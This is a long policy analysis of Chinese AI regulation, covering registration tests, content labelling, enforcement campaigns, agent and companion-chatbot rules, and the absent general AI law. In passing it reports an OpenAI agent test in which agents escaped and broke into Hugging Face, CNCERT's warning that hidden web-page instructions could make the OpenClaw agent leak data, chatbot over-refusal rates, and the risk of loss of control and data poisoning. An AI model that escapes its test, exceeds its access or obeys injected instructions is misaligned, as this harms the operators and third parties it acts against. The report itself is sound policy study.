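One failure is enough for the assessor to mark the model's output as non-compliant. The chatbot refuses too many questions it should answer, so making it refuse more won't help. Suppose the engineers retrain it to refuse less. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, or 4%, which passes, but it also refuses only 282 of the 300 it should decline, or 94%, which fails. To meet both limits, the company has to train the model to distinguish officially acceptable political questions from unacceptable ones, because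 blocking every question that mentions politics would fail the test.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The pass marks are the same in both documents, but their formal status changed. The 90% requirement for answers is in the main text of the 2025 standard, while the question banks, the refusal rates and the thresholds for training data are now in an annex marked "for reference". The 2,000-question bank is therefore more a benchmark for assessors than a separate duty.

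Some checks became stricter. The 4,000-item sample now applies separately to text, images, audio and video, so a model trained on all four needs 16,000 items checked by hand. Companies must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and keep content filters on models that run on a user's own device. Other rules were dropped or relaxed. TC260 no longer requires companies that build on another firm's model to choose a registered one or to assess the supply chain for their chips, as it did in 2024. Companies may also now decide how many times a user can enter illegal content before they act, provided they announce the number. The 2024 limit was three times in a row or five times in a day.

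Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, notes that the final standard gives much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. The center questions how enforceable the stricter measures are while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

### The missing frontier risks

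None of the 31 risks concerns CBRN weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists, or loss of control. The standard's cybersecurity provisions require companies to protect their own systems from injected instructions, data theft and other attacks. An assessor could ask about nerve agents under "other content prohibited by laws" or under danger to physical health, but the standard does not require this. This is consistent with the finding of two academics, Zou and Zhang, that the Interim Measures are particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content.

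Adding a few weapons questions to the bank wouldn't help much, because the 90% pass mark applies to all the answers together and no risk has its own minimum. A risk with 20 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply about 10 of the 1,000 in a sample. A model could get all of them wrong and lose only one percentage point. Averaging makes some sense for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm, but a single accurate set of instructions for a pathogen could cause a disaster. The test also records only how the model answers a fixed set of questions. CAISI's tests of models with weakened safeguards give a better idea of what a model can do.

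The 2024 document did mention these dangers. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage. Removing this safety duty was strictly a Chinese retreat, but the duty was very weak. Companies had to assess themselves against chapters 5 to 8, and the passage was in chapter 4, so no company had to show that it had complied. TC260 may also have thought the subject belonged in its Framework, which had appeared in the meantime.

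### How the 2023 rules were softened

A clearer example of easing came before the Interim Measures took effect. The final text of July 2023 was easier on companies in most respects than the draft the CAC published on 11 April, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

Sun and Zeng compare the draft with the final version. The draft required companies to ensure that their training data was authentic, accurate, objective and diverse, which is practically impossible for anyone who trains on large parts of the internet. The final version requires "effective measures" to improve the data. It also dropped the three-month deadline for preventing a model from generating the same illegal content again, added the exemption for research and internal use, and limited the security assessment to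 services that could influence public opinion. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, adds that the final text removed the requirement to ask users for their real identities and the ban on profiling them.

The final version also dropped the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Sun and Zeng rightly treat this as a relaxation, but companies can still be fined under the other laws that Article 21 cites. A few provisions became stricter, including the one that extends the rules to services based abroad.

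Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts, research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. They also point to new articles that promote AI development and to the six other agencies that issued the rules with the CAC, some of which oversee industry and science. The pattern is familiar from Brussels and Washington, where a regulator proposes strict rules, industry objects, and ministries that want growth help to weaken the rules. Neither the April draft nor the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive ever had legal force, so softening one and dropping the other weren't retreats in the sense used here. Anyone who counts the loss of the directive against Europe should also count the softening of the draft against China.

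### Registrations, delays and costs

By the end of 2025, 748 generative-AI services had completed national registration, 446 of them that year, according to MLex. Local regulators had registered another 435 apps that call those models. The CAC announced 48 more services and 46 more apps for January and February 2026, and 72 services and 49 apps for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert. These figures add up to 868 services and 530 apps by the end of April 2026. Service registrations fell from about 37 a month in 2025 to 30 a month in the first four months of 2026.

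The system has approved many products, some of them quickly at the start. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, though they caution that some of these companies may have registered voluntarily. Other companies had to delay launches, according to Sheehan. The published totals don't show how common such delays were, because they include only services that completed the process, not those that failed, gave up or were still waiting.

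The direct cost of the test is probably modest. For a text chatbot, people have to read at least 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions, which costs very little compared with training a large model. Filtering the whole training set and employing monitors for as long as the service runs must cost more, and for a small company the uncertain wait for clearance could matter more than either expense.

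### When something goes wrong

In September 2025 TC260 issued a guide to handling emergencies in generative-AI services, nine months after releasing a draft. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the country's first structured plan for such incidents. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The types include AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, so the guide covers at least one frontier risk that the registration test leaves out.

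The guide follows the four phases of China's general emergency law. During prevention and preparedness, a company plans for incidents. Monitoring and early warning includes automated checks of user inputs and model outputs. The company contains the incident in the response phase and reviews its performance during recovery.

All of this is advice. The binding duty to report comes from the Interim Measures, which require a company to tell the authorities when it discovers illegal content or catches people using its service for illegal activities. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours or days, and it doesn't separately require reports of a dangerous capability or a model that escapes its operators' control. A company that found its unreleased model breaking into outside systems would have no obvious duty under the Interim Measures to report it. By contrast, according to Zhang and colleagues,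 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

AI has also entered China's emergency planning at the highest level. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues define catastrophic risks as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering them. Listing AI with earthquakes and infectious diseases does suggest that officials are thinking about large-scale harm. The kind of harm they have in mind is less clear, because the plan's word for "security" is again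 *anquan*, which could cover a wave of false rumours as well as a runaway model. The listing also does not require developers to test for anything before release.

### A proposal to test for dangerous capabilities

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, want to use the registration system to close this gap. They propose that the CAC require two additions for approval. One is a frontier safety policy, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and commits to specific safeguards if a model acquires them. Several Western companies have published such policies, and California and New York have written similar requirements into law. Chinese developers would file theirs with the records they already keep on training data and monitoring, and would have to define several thresholds above the current model's abilities.

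The second addition is a set of tests for catastrophic risk alongside the existing 31. The paper suggests using the evaluations for frontier models developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute. Regulators could let companies set their own danger thresholds, as California does, or set fixed thresholds themselves and prescribe the safeguards required at each.

The practical argument for this plan is strong. The CAC already has a register, an assessment routine and the power to keep a public service off the market, so it wouldn't have to build a new licensing system. The paper also argues that voluntary policies are fragile, citing Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It treats TC260's 2024 passage on self-replication and weapons as a precedent, and the numerical pass marks in the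 current standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set limits on capabilities. That last inference is doubtful, because the pass marks measure how often a model produces forbidden answers. A regulator willing to count those may not be ready to judge whether a model could help a novice make a virus.

The paper acknowledges that its approach works best for foreseeable and measurable dangers, and that companies may hide or underreport bad results when they assess themselves. A recommended standard may be enough to start with, but the paper says a future AI law would give the system a firmer legal basis. In the meantime, the CAC might be able to base a binding rule on the Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025 and which now covers monitoring and assessing AI risks.

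Timing is a harder problem, because companies register when they are ready to offer a service to the public, and some of the worst accidents could happen earlier. OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a check at launch would have come too late to stop them. A frontier safety policy could include promises about models still in development, but a Chinese company that kept its most capable model for internal use would never have to file one. To cover that company, the CAC would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 as well as change the test.

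## Labels on AI-generated content, and how the content rules are enforced

China checks AI services through registration before they open to the public, and it regulates what they produce afterwards through labelling rules that took effect on 1 September 2025. The CAC issued the rules that March with MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, and they are available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). They are binding and cover text, images, audio and video, and regulators have publicly punished companies for breaking them. But they do almost nothing about loss of control or weapons, so critics question whether they count as AI safety.

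### Labels for people and labels for machines

Output that could confuse or mislead the public needs an explicit label, which people can see or hear. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), which sets out the label's form. The standard's list of typical uses includes chatbots, voice cloning, face swaps and generators of images, music and video, so few consumer tools are exempt.

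| Medium | Explicit label |
|---|---|
| Text | A written notice or a small "AI" corner mark at the start, at the end or in the middle |
| Image | A written notice at an edge or corner, with letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short), at the start, at the end or in the middle |
| Video | A written notice at an edge or corner of the opening frame, with letters of the same minimum height, for at least two seconds |

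A written or spoken notice must include "AI", or the Chinese term for it, and either "generated" or "synthesised". A chatbot can keep the notice on the screen instead of adding it to every answer.

The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. It goes in a field named "AIGC" and records:

- a status code: 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated and 3 for suspected;
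- the company that generated the content and its number for the item;
- the platform that distributed the content and its own number for the item.

Two spare fields can hold security information such as a digital signature. A signature can expose tampering but can't stop anyone from deleting the whole label. Watermarks, which are hidden in the picture or sound itself, are harder to remove, but the rules only encourage them. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's technology bureau, explains in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) that watermarking is too complex for many small and medium-sized websites.

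### One video, from the app to the platform

In August 2025 Wang Hao, who runs a bed and breakfast in Lanzhou, posted a video of his "new Maybach". The car was AI-generated, but nothing on the screen indicated this. People congratulated him and old friends rang to ask for loans, according to Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026).

Suppose Wang had waited a month and used a Chinese app to make a vertical clip 1,080 pixels wide. The app would have to show a notice on the opening frame in letters at least 54 pixels high (5% of 1,080). It would also write code 1, the company's name and a number for the clip into the metadata. The downloaded file would keep both labels. Wang could ask for a copy without the visible notice, but it would still contain the metadata. The company's terms would have to make clear that he was now responsible for labelling, and the company would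 have to keep a log for at least six months.

When Wang uploads the clip, he must declare that AI made it. The platform checks the file and chooses one of three notices:

- If the metadata identifies the clip as AI-generated, the notice confirms it.
- If the metadata is missing but Wang has declared the clip, the notice tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If he hasn't declared it either, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the clip as suspected AI content.

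The platform then adds the clip's status and the platform's own name and number to the metadata. The file keeps the details of only the latest platform, to hold down costs. An investigator could trace the clip back to the app, but not through every platform that had carried it.

Both labels are easy to remove. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and trimming the first two seconds of a video may remove the visible notice. The rules forbid malicious removal and supplying tools for it, but that is unlikely to deter a fraudster. Once both labels are gone, the platform depends on the user's honesty or its own detection software. Yu confirms that the rules don't require platforms to detect AI content, again because of the cost.

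Other videos never get a label. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it at home. Nobody is then providing a service to the public, so the rules don't require anyone to label the video when the model makes it. The user only has to declare that it is AI-generated when uploading it to a Chinese platform. Foreign services that don't serve the Chinese public don't have to write the "AIGC" field, and Chinese law doesn't require foreign platforms to read it. The system also needed work within China, where more than 30 companies in a Shanghai alliance have been testing whether they can recognise each other's implicit labels, according to lawyers writing on Mondaq.

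The labels therefore work best on people like Wang, who use ordinary apps and aren't trying very hard to deceive anyone.

### How many labels are missing

According to Yu, in the first four months Chinese AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey by TC260's secretariat a month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them helpful. These figures come from the agency in charge, and they don't give a compliance rate, because nobody has published how many items lacked a required label.

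A later drive suggests that labelling mistakes were common. Platforms corrected or added labels on short videos 1.275 million times in about two months and removed 241,000 videos, according to a July 2026 CAC notice carried in 钛媒体's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台*. The drive also covered scenes staged by actors, so the figures don't show how many AI labels were missing.

Independent researchers have tested how Western platforms label AI-generated content, but there is no known equivalent for Chinese platforms. For an audit in March 2026, Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The results were inconsistent. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, but other gaps remained, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.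 Part of the problem, according to a statement in an earlier Indicator article, is that platforms sometimes read a file's metadata for internal purposes without showing users the result. China's rules address this by requiring platforms that find the metadata to display a notice.

An outside audit of Douyin or Weibo would have its own limits. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labels on social media under EU law, could not fully observe invisible metadata or content that platforms had deleted. It urges caution in comparing platforms by their labelling rates.

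### The European and Californian versions

The European Union and California have passed labelling laws too, and both came into effect after China's.

| | China | EU: Article 50 of the AI Act | California: SB 942 and AB 853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market | Summer 2026 for AI providers; later for platforms and device makers |
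| AI providers covered | Those serving the public in mainland China | Those whose systems generate synthetic content | Those with more than a million monthly users or visitors |
| Machine-readable mark | Metadata in generated files | On text, images, audio and video | On images, audio and video |
| Duty on platforms | Check metadata and show a notice | None in Article 50 | Keep and disclose information on a file's origin |

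*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the two EU dates. The second gave existing systems four extra months, which is a short retreat by the definition used here. California also delayed its law, which was originally due to start in January 2026, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. China kept to its timetable and was eleven months ahead of the EU.

China also requires visible notices on more kinds of content than the EU does. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the EU duty to tell people that content is AI-generated applies to deepfakes and to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. EBU Spotlight (2026) describes the EU law as requiring a label on all AI-generated content, but that can only refer to the machine-readable mark.

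The Western laws set more demanding technical requirements. The EU requires AI output to be detectable as well as marked, and California requires AI providers to offer a free detection tool. The reliability of such tools is doubtful. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

### The Qinglang campaigns

Chinese regulators enforce the content and registration rules mainly through campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). The CAC sets targets, and local offices direct the platforms to clean up. A 2025 campaign against AI abuse dealt first with unregistered products, training data and missing labels, and then with rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. In Shanghai, the local regulator worked with 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, according to Mondaq.

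The CAC launched a second, four-month campaign in April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the campaign's first phase, including unregistered models, missing labels, "data poisoning" (tampering with training data to change a model's answers) and poor safety management of open-source models. The first phase also targeted tools and tutorials for removing labels. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) reported the results of that phase, and 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported the results of the second.

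| Campaign | Items removed or blocked | Accounts | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, to June 2025 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 | Over 2,700 agents |
| National, first phase, to July 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 websites, apps and agents |
| National, second phase, to September 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

The "agents" in these figures may be customised chatbots rather than autonomous systems. The September notice described offending agents with cover pictures, profiles and obscene conversations.

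The totals show that the CAC can get platforms to act quickly and on a very large scale. They are much weaker evidence about the enforcement of any particular rule, because the CAC doesn't say how many items were unlabelled, obscene or false. The campaigns have continued in narrower forms, including a November 2026 sweep against AI impersonation of public figures that removed another 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts, according to IT之家's *网信部门整治 AI 假冒公众人物* (2026).

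### Warnings for companies, arrests for users

In the best-known labelling case, the CAC announced action on 28 April 2026 against three products of ByteDance, the owner of Douyin: the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. The CAC announced no fine. 聯合新聞網's *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談* cites the business outlet Yicai as saying that regulators had not previously named and punished companies in public under the labelling rules. The CAC had published a batch of cases on unlabelled AI content in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*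 (2026).

Registration cases have ended similarly. In July 2024, regulators in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites that had offered generative AI without a safety assessment or registration and ordered them to stop.

The CAC does impose fines for failures in cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten cases that the CAC published in September 2026, and six ended in fines, all for such failures. Those fined include a hospital with 700 unpatched security holes and a property company that had collected facial data from more than 5,000 customers. Two other cases involved AI services. A company in Sichuan ran a chat and image app inside WeChat without visible labels, metadata or a safety assessment, and regulators had the app taken down. A company in Jiangsu passed users' questions to several large models through two websites that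 it had never assessed, and received a warning and a correction order.

So a company can lose its product under the AI rules, which may hurt more than a modest fine, but a large company that corrects the problem can expect a warning. This is partly because the labelling measures set no fines, and Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws and rules. Some of those penalties are severe. Mills puts the maximum fine for serious violations of the revised Cybersecurity Law at 10 million yuan. The September campaign notice also mentions fines for AI services that refuse to correct violations.

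Individuals face harsher treatment. The police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of 2026 and punished more than 190 people, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026). One user, surnamed Ma, faked a video of a glass bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that the police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, a term that covers detention and bail before trial. In Shanghai, a court sentenced one person to four years in prison and another to 18 months for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. Both had appealed when People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026) described the case.

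There is no public record of a Chinese penalty for a frontier safety failure, such as releasing a model that helps people build weapons or losing control of a system under test. This is mainly because the labelling and registration rules don't require testing for these dangers, so the CAC has had little to enforce.

### Censorship, fraud control or safety

Critics object that all this activity is censorship and fraud control under another name. To support this charge, China Media Project asked three chatbots approved for use in China, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The DeepSeek and Zhipu models named no programmes and praised the government's work, while Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and added official talking points. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". China Media Project's article also cites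 the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts AI that helps authoritarian governments to manipulate information among the catastrophic risks. On that view, a stricter content test increases the catastrophic risk from China's AI.

It is hard to dispute that the registration test is censorship, and parts of the campaigns also fit that description. In the second phase of the 2026 campaign, regulators penalised accounts for using AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West* with lurid plots, which may be in bad taste but is hardly a safety problem.

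Labels, by contrast, leave the content online and tell viewers something true about it, and two Western governments have adopted the same idea. They raise a privacy concern, because a company could presumably use an item's number to find the account that made it. The other half of the objection does apply to labels. They protect people from fraud and false rumours, but would do nothing to stop a model from breaking into a company's systems.

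One argument for the content rules is that they build a capacity to supervise AI that China could later use against larger risks. Chinese experts quoted in Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describe a shift from reviewing content after publication to controlling risks when a model generates it, which also improves the technical capacity for governing AI. Some of this work already overlaps with security in the Western sense. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that during the 2026 campaign, the developer MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software with AI, and DeepSeek added checks to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating its models.

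The reply is convincing about administrative power, since the cases above show that the CAC can summon ByteDance's managers and take an app offline. The proposal to add dangerous-capability tests to registration also relies on this power.

The reply is much weaker on expertise. Removing six million posts takes software and many moderators, whereas finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes a few specialists, access to the model before release and a willingness to test it without its safeguards. Nothing in the campaign figures suggests that the CAC has been building that kind of team. In 2026 it also had an opportunity to look beyond content when it made the safety management of open-source models a target, but the only open-source result in its July figures was the removal of nine datasets.

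## New rules for agents and companion chatbots, and the missing general AI law

China's registration test and labelling rules mainly concern the content that AI services give people. In 2026 regulators turned to two kinds of product that can do harm in other ways: AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and companion chatbots, which maintain a relationship with the user. Regulators issued binding rules with fines for companion chatbots, while for agents they published a policy document and planned a mandatory standard. The general AI law that the State Council had put on its agenda in 2023 still did not appear.

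### The agent policy of May 2026

OpenClaw, an agent that users install themselves, had already alarmed officials after spreading quickly in China early in 2026. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, lists the warnings that followed. The industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged some versions on 5 February. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data, and that it could misinterpret what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users.

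On 8 May the CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, published a 38-point policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it in full. Half of the points name uses the government wants to encourage, including factory scheduling, court paperwork and "public opinion guidance". Ten deal with safety and governance.

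Point 8 lists "loss of operational control" as a risk, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities, but the policy doesn't define the phrase. In an interview the same day, published in English as Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official attributed both "behavioral loss-of-control" and unauthorised actions to agents' high autonomy and broad permissions. An office agent that deletes the wrong folder would probably fit that description, so the term seems to cover ordinary malfunctions as well as a system that nobody can stop.

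The policy also calls for better ways to detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. This passage is in point 2, which is about developing the industry's tools, and sits next to components for memory and perception. It calls for the development of tools such as detectors for abnormal behaviour, but doesn't say which companies must have them, how well they must work or by when. Reuters overstated this in September, in an article carried by The Standard, when it reported that the rules "require developers" to improve these abilities.

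Point 6 sorts decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it. An agent booking travel might compare trains by itself but ask before it pays. The policy leaves open where the boundaries lie for payments, file deletions or loan approvals, the examples Geopolitechs raises. The final say is also less useful when an agent acts faster than its user can follow, especially if the action can't be undone.

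Supervision depends on where people use an agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mostly on self-assessment, platforms and industry rules. This resembles the EU's treatment of high-risk systems and has the same weakness for frontier AI. A very capable general-purpose agent could fall into the lighter tier just because a company sells it for office work.

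The policy has no penalty clause. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines", which is about right because it sets out what officials should work on and what companies can expect. Any binding duty would have to come from another instrument.

Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts find American fears about runaway agents overstated, because they assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. The experts argue that people can limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. That is reasonable for a well-secured agent, but the limits can fail. Two months after the policy came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face.

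### The planned mandatory standard

The binding rules for agents are supposed to come from a mandatory national standard. The standards authority approved the project, titled "General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application", around the start of July 2026. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *SAC Approves Key Mandatory Standards involving Intelligent and Connected Vehicles* that the CAC will supervise the work and TC260 will lead it. China Mobile, CNCERT and a state electronics standards institute head the drafting. China's standards press expects it to be the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security. The drafters are preparing an English translation alongside it.

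Approval of a project only starts the drafting, and in September Reuters still described the standard as one China had begun to draft. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that the standard would extend Chinese rules beyond content and training data to systems that can act on their own.

Once in force, it would bind companies by law, unlike the registration test, and SESEC expects regulators to use it for market access. But it covers agents offered to the public, so unless the drafters widen its scope, it would not apply to a company testing a powerful agent on its own computers. The generative-AI measures don't cover such testing either. The title again uses *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, so it will be clear only from the final text whether the "security requirements" include tests for loss of control or mostly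 concern data, permissions and content.

Other standards are further along. On 26 June the standards authority released seven guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the authority plans to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Investigators could then trace an agent to its developer after an accident, but the codes wouldn't prevent one. From 29 July to 12 August, TC260 also took comments on a guide to security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. A proposed standard on how agents handle data deals more directly with human control. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), it includes stricter controls for critical infrastructure,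 state bodies and automated high-risk operations, with mandatory checks by two people "where necessary".

### Companion chatbots

Five agencies, among them the CAC and the police ministry, published rules on humanlike services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research unless these involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the rules article by article.

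Suppose a company in Shenzhen runs an app in which people talk to a virtual boyfriend. It would have to make changes in several parts of the product:

- **Launch.** The company must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office before it opens. It must do so again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology changes the service significantly. App stores must check that it has done this before they list the app.
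- **Dependence.** The company may not design the app to replace real social contact, or have it flatter users excessively to make them dependent. If an adult shows signs of dependence, the app must display pop-ups saying that the conversation is AI-generated, and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. When a user wants to leave, the virtual boyfriend may not keep talking to hold them there.
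- **Minors.** Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or family member. Minors can use other humanlike services in a special mode with time limits, and those under 14 need a guardian's consent. Parents must be able to see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending.
- **Crises.** If a user is in extreme distress, the app must respond calmly and encourage them to seek help. If it detects a risk of suicide or another threat to life, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
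- **Conversations.** Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. The company needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the chats, unless another law allows it.

Some of these duties conflict with each other. Companies have to monitor very intimate conversations to notice dependence or suicidal thoughts, and they have to find out users' ages to protect minors. The rules partly address this through encryption, access controls and limits on sharing the data, but companies must still monitor the conversations.

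The penalties are light for a large company. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. A company that refuses or commits a serious violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same range that the CAC dropped from its generative-AI rules in 2023. If the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Regulators can also order the company to stop providing the service.

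The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered emotional interaction in general, but the agencies narrowed the final text to ongoing emotional interaction. The CAC had also narrowed its generative-AI rules between draft and final text in 2023.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final text on other grounds. They find its central concepts imprecise and want it to separate the duties of companies that offer a service directly from those of companies behind it. They also argue that the rules identify vulnerable users too crudely and should take mental health into account. This seems sensible, because a depressed adult may be at more risk from a companion app than a healthy pensioner.

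These rules address manipulation, a real AI risk, and regulate how a system behaves towards a person over time as well as the content of single answers. They have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. They would apply to a model that resists shutdown only if it did so by emotionally manipulating a user.

### A clause in the Cybersecurity Law, and ethics review

The revised Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of the new texts. Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". This wording comes from an article by the Chinese law professor Zou Xuegeng, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Zou welcomes Article 20 because it puts into statute a balance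 between development and security that had been scattered across agency rules.

The state is the subject of every verb in the clause, so the clause requires nothing of developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* likewise concludes that it introduces no new legal requirements. It may still provide the legal basis for a later CAC rule on AI risk.

The ethics-review measures, by contrast, do impose a duty. The earlier draft, which Georgetown's CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models and systems to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. The committee confirms that the technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Party.

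The final version is in force, although it is still labelled a trial in its title. Latham & Watkins dates its issue to 20 March 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, reports that ten departments published it on 2 April with immediate effect. Some high-risk activities also need expert review. Latham & Watkins describes these as activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, which fits a companion app better than a model with dangerous hacking skills.

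The duty is unusually broad because it falls on organisations that create AI, so it can apply to models that never become public services, which the generative-AI measures exempt. But a committee that the developer has set up or hired conducts most reviews. Some committees could ask whether a model might help someone make a pathogen, while others could approve the same model after checking only its politics.

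### The general AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 said that a draft "AI Law" was being prepared for the NPC Standing Committee. Several groups of scholars published model laws in response. The wording then changed, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* and later official texts show.

| Date | Document | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council legislative plans | A draft "AI Law" for the NPC Standing Committee |
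| May 2025 | State Council legislative plan | "Advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI" |
| May 2025 | NPC legislative plan | "Legislative projects" on AI's healthy development, much as in 2024 |
| March 2026 | NPC Standing Committee work report | More research on AI legislation |
| May 2026 | State Council legislative plan | Faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development |

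The March 2026 report put AI well behind other subjects. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) lists laws that the legislature planned to make that year, including one on transnational corruption, but lists AI only as a subject for research. CGTN (2026) reports the same distinction. The legislature had passed the corruption law by November. It was not short of capacity in general, since MLex counts six new laws and 14 amendments among the items the legislature had adopted over the previous year.

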